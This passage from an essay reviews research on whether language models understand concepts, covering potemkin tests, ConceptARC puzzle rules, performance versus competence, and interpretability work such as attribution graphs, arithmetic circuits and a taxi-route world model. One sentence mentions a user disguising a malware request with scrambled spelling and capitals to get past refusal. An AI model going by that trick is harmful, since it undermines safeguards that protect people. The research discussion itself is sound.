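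The average was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves on about 11 per cent of the examples. GPT-4o was the least consistent, at 0.64, or 32 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 0.03.

A low inconsistency score doesn't show that a model has the right interpretation. If a model wrote poems about blossoms when asked for haiku, and later accepted them as haiku because they were about blossoms, it would be perfectly consistent.

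Another automated test started from a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade the answers. It also had to introduce a subtle error into each answer and grade the result. The average potemkin rate was 0.62. This rate is again doubled, so about 31 per cent of the grades were wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answer, which the test would not detect. They argue that any disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading. That conclusion seems too strong. In one example, Claude worked out correctly that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. It might have misunderstood what a third cousin is, or it might have miscounted the generations. The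 two automated tests also give different results for o3-mini, which was almost perfectly consistent about its own examples but had a rate of 0.66 on this test, slightly worse than average.

### How much the potemkins show

The theory assumes that people who understand a concept well enough to define it can also use it. Teachers will know students who have memorised definitions they can't use. Some of Gary Lupyan's subjects could state the rule for even numbers but still called 798 odd, a mistake the theory doesn't allow for.

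Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too weak a keystone, so they ran a further analysis in which a model passed the keystone only if it also classified several examples correctly. Models that met this stricter standard answered the next ten questions correctly only modestly more often. So the errors were not confined to concepts whose initial examples the models had misclassified.

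But the study does not compare the models with people. The researchers say that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes shown in the paper, but they chose those mistakes to illustrate this claim. Some tasks look hard even for people. To test whether models could classify biases, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had three psychologists vote on whether each post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". Without knowing how often other people would agree with the psychologists' majority vote, it is hard to say how bad an error rate of 30 or 40 per cent is.

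The errors also don't show what the models were responding to, because the researchers didn't design examples in which a particular signal and a defining feature pointed to different answers. A model that rejects a slant rhyme has misapplied the concept, but it may have relied on the spelling, miscounted a sound or guessed. Models may make these errors because separate mechanisms produce their definitions and their judgements, but the answers alone can't confirm this.

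The study provides good evidence that, for these seven models, the ability to define a concept was a poor guide to the ability to use it. Even if one of them had perfectly explained what a haiku is, a user would have had little reason to trust it to pick out the haiku in a set of poems.

### Puzzles with more than one rule

A puzzle that asks for both an answer and a rule makes it easier to see what a model may be relying on. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), Odouard and Mitchell argued that a test of a concept should use it in many different settings. One model scored 89 per cent on an ordinary set of visual puzzles. On new puzzles about two ideas the original set had covered, it scored only 62 per cent for things staying the same and 68 per cent for things increasing or decreasing.

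Their approach led to ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". It follows the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether machines could infer a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

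*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025; revised and retitled in 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on these puzzles. The models received each grid either as an image or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Given text and no tools, o3 produced the correct grid for 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, Gemini for 66.0 per cent and Claude for 60.2 per cent. People scored 73 per cent in an earlier study, though they saw images.

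The models also had to state the rule. The researchers graded a rule as intended if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, as unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and as incorrect if it didn't fit them. They used the same grades for the rules that people had given for correct grids.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. Suppose a column has four shapes of equal size, coloured blue, green, yellow and red from top to bottom, with colour numbers 1, 3, 4 and 2. Both rules remove the blue and red shapes. If the top two shapes swap colours, the intended rule still removes the top and bottom shapes, but Gemini's rule removes the second and fourth. Gemini's rule gave the wrong answer on the puzzle's real test grid.

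The colour codes are an unusual signal here because the digit for each colour was arbitrary. People who saw the coloured grids could not have used the codes. They might have done so if they had received rows of digits instead, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

In the text version, 68.4 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an intended rule, 22.4 per cent with an unintended rule and 9.2 per cent with an incorrect rule. The shares for people were 74.0, 3.2 and 4.1 per cent, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining answers. Excluding those answers, people gave an intended rule 91.1 per cent of the time. So people relied on the intended idea more often than o3 did, although the size of the gap depends on what people were thinking when they gave the unclassified answers.

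Calculations from the published percentages also show how often o3 got the grid right with each kind of rule. It stated an intended rule for 262 puzzles and got the grid right in 253 of them, or about 97 per cent. It stated an unintended rule for 136 puzzles and got 83 right, or 61 per cent. All of those unintended rules fitted the puzzle's examples, but in more than a third of cases the new grid was in effect a contrast case, where the coincidence behind the rule no longer held.

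The results were very different when the puzzles were presented as images. Without tools, o3 produced the correct grid for only 5.6 per cent of them, but stated the intended rule for about 30 per cent. Both figures rose when it could run code, which it used partly to analyse the images. The table compares how often o3 produced the correct grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not it applied that rule correctly.

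| Version given to o3 | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no tools | 77.1% | 54.6% |
| Text, with tools | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Images, no tools | 5.6% | 30.4% |
| Images, with tools | 29.2% | 40.0% |

Accuracy therefore overstates how well o3 found the intended ideas with text and understates how well it did with images. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so a model could work out that it had to remove the top and bottom objects and still draw the wrong grid. Even with tools, about half of o3's classifiable answers to the image puzzles contained a visual error of this kind, as did more than three quarters of Gemini's.

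These results depend on the researchers' judgement about what counts as the intended rule. When four of them independently graded the same 192 rules, pairs agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average. The models' answers also varied. In three runs on 48 of the test grids, only 54 to 56 per cent of the rules received the same grade every time, though the overall shares stayed stable. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model generally approaches a puzzle. The rule a model states also may not be the one it used, although the stated rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of cases.

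### When a failure hides an ability

Cognitive scientists would describe o3's results as a gap between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard for success under ideal conditions. A nervous student, for example, may be competent and still perform badly.

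Millière and Rathkopf complain that people apply this distinction to language models mostly in one direction. Critics readily say that a model might score well without being competent, but are slower to consider that a competent model might score badly. Millière and Rathkopf trace this habit to a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit models with human abilities on too little evidence. But it can lead to the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this bias with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial".

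One form of the bias is to assume that a model fails a test because it lacks the ability being tested, when the test may also require some other ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar: asking it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and checking which sentence it gives the higher probability. Checking probabilities often gave better results, since a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

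Comparisons with people can be unfair for similar reasons. In a study of sentences with several nested clauses, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation than a test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal calculation before answering. In one example, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to complete the sentence by naming what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. If a test had stopped it early, the model would have failed a problem it could solve.

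The same worry applies to some of the potemkins. One kind of generation task required a model to invent a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still get the table wrong. But the editing and classification tasks were often simpler, so difficulty can't explain all the failures.

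Sometimes a model does badly because of how it takes in the problem. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, found that models did badly on a range of reasoning tasks without special training, but that adjusting a small number of the weights that encode the input made their performance nearly perfect. The improvement did not always carry over to other sets of problems, so it is hard to say whether the adjustment revealed a general ability or taught the models something about those particular problems.

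Anthropocentric bias can also affect how people judge success. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's method just because people would use another. A model can add if it uses an unfamiliar but general procedure, but not if it has only memorised a table of sums, because it will then fail on new ones. They conclude that competence depends on how general and flexible a method is, rather than how human it is.

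By that standard, some of the unintended rules in ConceptARC deserve more credit than others. Sorting shapes by the numbers that stand for their colours is a poor method, because recolouring the shapes can change the result. But Beger and colleagues also criticise Gemini for a rule it used in a puzzle about inside and outside. Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid, which they see as a substitute for recognising that one thing contains another. Yet being outside a closed shape arguably means being able to reach the edge of the grid without crossing the shape, so a model that checks for such a path may have found a defining feature and described it in unfamiliar terms.

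Beger and colleagues' grading doesn't separate unintended rules that exploit a coincidence from those that express the right idea in an unusual way. Anyone who uses their figures to ask whether models respond to the grounds of a description needs that distinction. The large number of wrong grids that came with unintended rules suggests that many of these rules did exploit coincidences. Beger and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to test humanlike reasoning, and that people need models whose ideas they can recognise. They also say that unintended rules aren't incorrect.

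### Models since then

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of the potemkin tests on current models, though an unpublicised one may exist. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models on ConceptARC either. These studies therefore don't show how often the best current models confuse a signal with a defining feature.

Scores on the original ARC puzzles have risen a lot since the first competitions. In an early competition, the best program solved about 21 per cent of the hidden puzzles, even with three attempts at each. The best program in the 2024 competition reached about 54 per cent. An early version of o3 then scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent when it used more computation. The puzzles differed each time, but probably not enough to explain so large a rise.

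Even a perfect score would not show which rules a model used. In one ConceptARC puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shape that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule often works, because the shapes on top hide parts of the one at the bottom. It gave the right answer for the examples and would have done so for every test grid in that puzzle. But it would wrongly pick a thin cross lying on top of a nearly complete square.

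In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the usual colour codes. They replaced each digit in the ARC puzzles with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, but kept the puzzles and their intended rules the same. In two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent and from 80.8 to 67.1 per cent. On a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 22.5 to 16.8 per cent and from 23.5 to 13.5 per cent.

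Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 had become too used to the digits through training on ARC puzzles, and may have used shortcuts based on their numerical values. It may also simply find grids of punctuation marks harder to read. Keeping the digits but changing which colour each one stands for would test this, because it would disrupt any rule that depends on the order of the colour codes without making the grid unfamiliar. GPT-5.2 still solved well over half of the easier puzzles without the digits, so it can't have relied on their numerical values for most of its success.

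*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, July 2026) tested whether leading and mid-level models could tell which rules, if any, had changed between two versions of a formal system. The models often noticed a difference but struggled to identify the changed rules, especially when several changes interacted. The study did not use contrast cases for a description, but it shows why it matters whether a test asks only for a verdict. A model could correctly report that a system had changed without being able to say what had changed.

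## What the inside of a model shows

Pfungst could work out what Clever Hans was responding to only by changing what the horse saw and heard. Researchers with a copy of a language model can also record every number inside it while it answers, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes. In principle, they could find out directly whether a model that accepts the printer poem has counted its syllables, but they would first have to work out what the numbers represent.

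### Internal features, connections and circuits

For each token of a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to its numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons combine information already in the list or retrieve information associated with it. After the last layer, the list determines the probability of each possible next token.

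One can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Directions in this space seem to represent things. Each such direction is an internal feature, which is more active the further the point lies along it. A model needs far more internal features than it has neurons, so their directions partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a single neuron usually responds to a mix of unrelated things.

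Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found inside Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active when a text mentioned the bridge in any of several languages or only hinted at it ("the colored bridge in SF"), and when a picture showed it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it did not simply stand for bridges or famous landmarks.

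Two internal features are connected when one raises or lowers the activity of the other. For example, a connection from the feature for Michael Jordan to the feature for basketball lets a model complete a sentence about which sport he plays. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one procedure, such as adding two numbers.

Even a perfect match between an internal feature and a thing in the world doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity that always matches the number of syllables in a line. The model might still judge haiku by whether they mention blossoms, much as BERT could tell subjects from objects but judged sentence pairs by their shared words. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory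 that printed it, but nobody who navigates by the map uses that information.

Yetman therefore sets four conditions which, if a system meets them all, are enough for an internal state to represent something:

- the state carries information about the thing;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables the system to behave in robust ways that relate to the thing;
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

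A correlation shows only that the information is present in the model. To test whether the feature affects the output, researchers change it while keeping the text the same. When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum and Claude was asked about its physical form, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

That experiment, though, set the feature to a level the model would never reach by itself. It shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it normally does. Researchers can run a gentler test by suppressing a feature while the model handles an ordinary text, or by replacing its value with the value from another ordinary text. If changing a model's internal count for the last line of the printer poem from five to six also changed the verdict to "not haiku", that would be good evidence that the count mattered.

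### How researchers trace a single answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that led to one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that Anthropic used on Claude. They first train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's blocks of neurons. The largest such network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units. Only about a hundred units are active for any token, so people can often work out what a unit stands for from the texts that activate it.

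The researchers then choose a prompt. The second network never reproduces the model exactly, so they add back whatever it missed as "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the model's original run on that prompt. The combined system gives exactly the original output for the prompt, and the contributions of the units add up. If unit *s* has activity *a* and the path from *s* to unit *t* has weight *w*, then *s* contributes *a* × *w* to the input of *t*.

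Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "blossom" unit has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 on its path to a "haiku" unit, while a "five syllables" unit has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.1. Activity times weight gives a contribution of 1.0 from the blossom unit and 0.3 from the syllable unit, so the "haiku" verdict depends mainly on the blossoms.

A full graph can have millions of such links, even for a short prompt. The researchers keep those that matter most to the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Because the second network might produce the same output as the original model through a different computation, they then suppress or amplify some of the original's internal features and check whether the others respond as the graph predicts. The predictions were fairly accurate a few layers later but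 much less accurate after many layers.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, and sometimes that is what needs explaining. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a unit that responds to correct options. It did not show how the model identified the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes their graphs "essentially useless". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a method for explaining attention patterns.

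Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, are another gap. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes. The graphs also leave out inactive internal features, even though a model may answer a question partly because something has switched off its tendency to decline.

### A diagnosis between the symptoms and the question

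Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a case that Queloz and Beckmann discuss at length, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to complete a sentence saying which one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely continuation was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named.

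In the graph, the prompt activated internal features for preeclampsia, and these activated others for its further symptoms. If the model had only linked words that often occur together, the graph should have run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances". Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gall bladder and bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to "decreased appetite", which fits the rival diagnosis. So the model suggested asking about her vision because of the preeclampsia diagnosis.

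This does not show which of the woman's symptoms produced the diagnosis. Doctors define preeclampsia largely by high blood pressure that begins after the twentieth week of pregnancy, together with protein in the urine or signs of harm to an organ such as the liver. Her blood pressure is therefore a defining feature, while nausea only suggests the condition and is common in healthy pregnancies. A model could infer preeclampsia from nausea and headache, and then infer visual disturbances from preeclampsia, without giving the blood pressure much weight. Researchers could test this by lowering the blood pressure in the prompt while keeping the nausea, then removing the nausea while keeping the high blood pressure.

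### Adding on circles

Arithmetic avoids this problem because everyone agrees on what makes a sum correct. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that did only modular addition, where numbers start again after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. Queloz and Beckmann retell a story about an earlier network of this kind. It seemed only to have memorised its training examples, until a researcher went on holiday and left the training running. By the time the researcher returned, the network was also getting new sums right and had become simpler inside.

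Nanda and colleagues found that their network represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles. On a clock with 12 positions, one step is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 6, the network would add 240 degrees and 180 degrees to get 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees. A full turn leads back to the start, so the network would reach position 2, the correct answer, without having to subtract 12.

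The network still has to turn the angle back into a number. Suppose it scores each candidate *c* by how closely its angle matches the result:

score(*c*) = cos(30° × (8 + 6 − *c*))

The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 both score 0.87, so a little noise could make the network choose one of them instead. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from several circles that turn at different speeds. In this example, a second circle turns five times as fast, at 150 degrees a step.

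| Candidate | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

On the fast circle alone, 7 scores almost as high as the correct answer, and on the slow circle alone, 3 does. When the two circles are combined, the correct answer leads the next-highest answers by a full point, compared with only 0.13 on the slow circle alone. This procedure gives the right answer for any pair of numbers on the clock, whether or not the pair appeared in training.

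Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small general language model from Meta, adds months differently, as ordinary numbers. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and only later converts 14 into February. Researchers had already found that the model represents months in a circle, which fits the way they repeat after 12. Anyone who had relied on that finding alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model adds months.

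To show this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from questions about months into unrelated sums. The model then gave the predicted total in over 60 per cent of cases. This figure includes totals that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, which the model produced surprisingly often. It never answered with a month. Totals of 9 and 21 also led to different outputs, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of 12 months.

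Most of the adding takes place in 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. When the researchers silenced these 28, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they silenced all the other neurons in the layer instead, it fell only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons also use circles, but these repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. On the circle of 5, the total 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19. The circle of 2 rules out the odd numbers 9 and 19, and the circle of 20 rules out 4.

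Queloz and Beckmann cite this as a general and reliable procedure that could justify trusting the model with new sums. Feucht and colleagues report more mixed results. Even on questions that moved forward by at most one full cycle, the model answered 82 per cent correctly for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours. Most of the errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. In 63 per cent of the month questions that the model got wrong, the copied state still produced the right total, so the model often added correctly but failed at the later conversion. The researchers didn't study that conversion, or questions that count backwards, and they warn against assuming that other models add in the same way.

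### Actors' names and plausible premises

The same methods can reveal a shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, some actors' names appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. The model classified reviews reliably, but replacing a name with one from the opposite group often reversed the result.

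To find out how, the researchers took 200 positive reviews that contained a name associated with negative ones, and made a copy of each with a neutral name of the same length. They then transferred the model's activity between the two versions, one part at a time, and measured how the scores for "positive" and "negative" changed. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the name was influencing the verdict through certain attention heads before the model had fully processed the review.

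A model can also respond to a signal when it has a better procedure available. Queloz and Beckmann report that Kim and colleagues (2025) and Valentino and colleagues (2026) found a circuit that correctly judges an argument by its logical form, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible. Plausibility is only a signal of validity, which here depends on logical form, but the plausibility mechanisms often outweigh the circuit. For example, the model is more likely to accept "All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. All apples are fruits" than "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions", though both are valid (the second on the assumption that there are apples). The comparison is imperfect because one conclusion begins with "all" and the other with "some".

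People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe. Researchers can't easily strengthen the better mechanism in people and see what happens, but Rai and colleagues (2025) did this in models that had to balance brackets. Queloz and Beckmann report that amplifying the reliable mechanisms could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. Someone judging by the original answers would have concluded that those models didn't know how to balance brackets.

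### The taxi that lost its place

The best-documented case of an ability hidden by bad answers comes from a dispute about networks trained on taxi rides. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence of tokens giving the start, the destination and the turns taken, and the network had to predict the next turn. A turn is legal if a street leads that way from the taxi's current intersection, so the grounds of "legal turn" are the street layout and the taxi's position.

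The most accurate network gave legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its outputs, some streets had impossible orientations and others passed over the streets in between. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi off course three quarters of the time. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

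Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely accurate map inside this network. They identified a direction for each of about 4,500 intersections by averaging the network's activity over rides that passed through that intersection and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they could test, these directions revealed the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

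To check whether the network used the directions, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections next to the destination that required different turns to reach it. While the taxi was at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the network's internal state and added the direction of the second. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the second intersection. It never did so without the change, and random intersection directions produced that turn only 8 per cent of the time.

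The streets were harder to recover. When the researchers activated an intersection's direction and gave the network a legal turn, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6 per cent of streets. They also found a kind of internal compass pointing towards the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

If the map is good, something else must explain the illegal turns, and Beckmann and colleagues trace them to superposition. The directions that represent thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the taxi's position is weak, noise can activate the wrong intersection. This mistake often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. It becomes serious on long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training. Training rides began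 9 moves from the destination, whereas the test rides used to produce the tangled map began a median of 32 moves away. Even a driver with an excellent map would try to turn into nonexistent streets if she lost track of which corner she was on.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on the forced detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. That supports their diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detours still failed.

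Their defence also applies only to the network trained on random walks. For a network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read the taxi's position at only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and the network completed none of the detours. Adding some noise to the shortest routes in training raised the share of readable intersections to just 17.1 per cent. The original verdict looks about right for those networks. A better map does not always mean better navigation, either. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, got better results on taxi rides by using deeper networks and training them for longer. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network of the same shape completed 77.5 per cent of the detours and lost track of its position less often than the larger network, although its map was no better.

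### Sound circuitry

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding means having an internal feature that unites the different appearances of one thing, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding the state of the world requires connections that match the facts, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. Principled understanding requires a circuit that replaces many memorised facts with one rule, as in modular addition. A model might have a feature that unites "haiku" with its equivalents in other languages, and a connection from it to the poet Bashō, but no circuit that counts syllables.

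Cruder mechanisms remain alongside these, and Queloz and Beckmann's 2026 paper focuses on that mixture. They compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every day and know the case only from notes that earlier jurors left. Some jurors are experts, and others count how often a name comes up. The jury has to return a single verdict with no one in charge.

One proposal is that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". Sound circuitry consists of internal features, connections and circuits that match the parts of the subject that matter to the task. It would give reliable answers over a stated range of cases if the model applied it properly. In the given case, the circuitry must be present and active, operate on a correct picture of the case, and control the output.

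Each condition can fail separately. For instance, a model can have sound circuitry but not use it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3-8B does arithmetic with a small share of its neurons, and Queloz and Beckmann note that many of these respond only to a limited range of numbers.

| Condition | What goes wrong when it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
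| Present | The model has no suitable mechanism | A network that has only memorised its sums |
| Recruited | The mechanism stays inactive | Arithmetic neurons outside their range |
| Correctly recruited | The mechanism works on a mistaken picture of the case | The taxi's map with the wrong position |
| In control | Other mechanisms outweigh it | Logical form overridden by plausibility |

A model may also fail because it has too little computation, as Millière and Rathkopf argued. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which grows with the accuracy and generality of its circuitry, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry governs what the model does. The mixed model in the haiku example might have a crude way of counting syllables that it always uses, or an excellent one that the season word often overrides. In the first case it would need to learn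 a better way to count, but in the second it would only need to use its existing method more reliably.

Some evidence suggests that a model can have the mechanisms it needs but fail to rely on them. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study by Venhoff and colleagues (2026), who compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The base model already had patterns of activity for planning, checking and backtracking. A simple program that chose which of these patterns to trigger next closed most of the gap between the two models.

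### Two mistaken inferences

The mixture of mechanisms also makes it risky to draw conclusions from what researchers find inside a model. Suppose they find a circuit that counts syllables but is inactive for poems with unusual words. The model might count the syllables of those words with another circuit. Queloz and Beckmann call it the localisation fallacy to conclude that the model isn't counting the syllables of those poems, because this assumes that an ability must have a single location.

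Two kinds of evidence suggest that a model can have more than one mechanism for the same task. GPT-2 can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and if researchers suppress one of the attention heads that copy the name, others take over. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that would be enough for a task, penalising the reuse of earlier ones, and found several sets with little overlap. However, connections that are enough when everything else is switched off may not be the ones the intact model relies on. Backup mechanisms also complicate the tests described earlier, because the model may have relied on an internal feature even if suppressing it changes nothing.

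The heuristic exclusion fallacy is concluding that a model lacks understanding because part of its method is a rough rule. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the total is near 92, and another computes from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two pathways together give the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

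This does not excuse every shortcut, such as GPT-2's reliance on actors' names, even if that reliance is part of some larger method. The second pathway uses the last digits of 36 and 59, which are part of what makes 95 the right answer, whereas an actor's name does nothing to make a review positive. A tester can also check the whole combination of rough rules with contrast cases, and the film-review model failed that check.

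Queloz and Beckmann apply the same reasoning to potemkins, such as GPT-4o's failed ABAB rhyme. They point out that the model could explain the scheme and recognise the failure, so its apparent understanding wasn't entirely a facade. The circuitry needed to write the rhyme may have been missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden. The user gets a failed rhyme in each case, and the model's answers can't show which one occurred. This is a fair objection to calling the model's understanding an illusion, but it gives no reason to think the circuitry was there.

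### Who decides what an internal feature stands for

Queloz and Beckmann require an "independently warranted interpretation" of a model's internal states. In practice, a person names an internal feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and the name can easily be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because of what tended to come right after the places where it activated in their example texts. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could discover the mistake because they could run every relevant sum, which isn't possible with cases of the sunk cost fallacy.

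The name "the preeclampsia feature" can also mislead, because it refers to a group of features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no single internal feature that was active for all of them. They therefore group related features by hand, and two careful researchers might group them differently.

For haiku, a researcher might find an internal feature that is active for poems in 5-7-5 form and label it "5-7-5". But the feature might really respond to three short lines with the longest in the middle, which is how such poems usually look on the page. She could test this with a poem whose seven-syllable line contains only short words and looks shorter than the others. She would need contrast cases like this to tell whether the feature represents the syllable pattern that defines the form or only a signal of it. Testing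 the model's answers requires the same kind of cases, so looking inside a model adds to such tests but doesn't replace them.

She also can't learn from it whether a season word is one of the defining features. Queloz and Beckmann's definition allows for this, because it defines soundness relative to a standard of correctness for the task. The standard for addition is beyond dispute, which is one reason the clearest examples come from arithmetic.

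### From small models and single prompts to the models people use

Almost all the detailed evidence comes from small or old models. The taxi network's world has only a few thousand places and a handful of possible moves. Queloz and Beckmann argue that if a small network can form a general procedure, the same kind of architecture can do so on a larger scale. They also mention theoretical reasons why larger models might generalise better, such as having room for procedures that only rare tasks require. But they accept that a model able to form a general procedure may not form it or rely on it.

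An attribution graph covers one token of one answer. The preeclampsia graph is good evidence about that prompt, but Queloz and Beckmann say it justifies trust only in that type of diagnosis for that type of case. Even that may be too much trust without tests on further prompts that vary the symptoms. Many current models also write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, and a graph of the final token wouldn't explain how they produced the earlier ones.

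They respond that nobody needs to reverse-engineer a whole model to assess how it performs one kind of task. A developer could look for the relevant internal features, check that changing them changes the answers, and also test the model on unusual cases. Queloz and Beckmann report that the documents companies publish with new models increasingly include some such evidence. This approach seems reasonable, but it requires access to the model's internal states. The doctor in their example lacks that access and would have to rely on what the company chose to examine.

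### Whether the mechanism is the understanding

A pocket calculator has circuitry that matches the structure of addition. Whenever someone presses the keys, the circuitry is active, works on the right digits and controls the display. If the definition applied to calculators, they would understand addition for numbers that fit on the screen. The Chinese room with the counting book would also meet the definition, at least for five-character quatrains.

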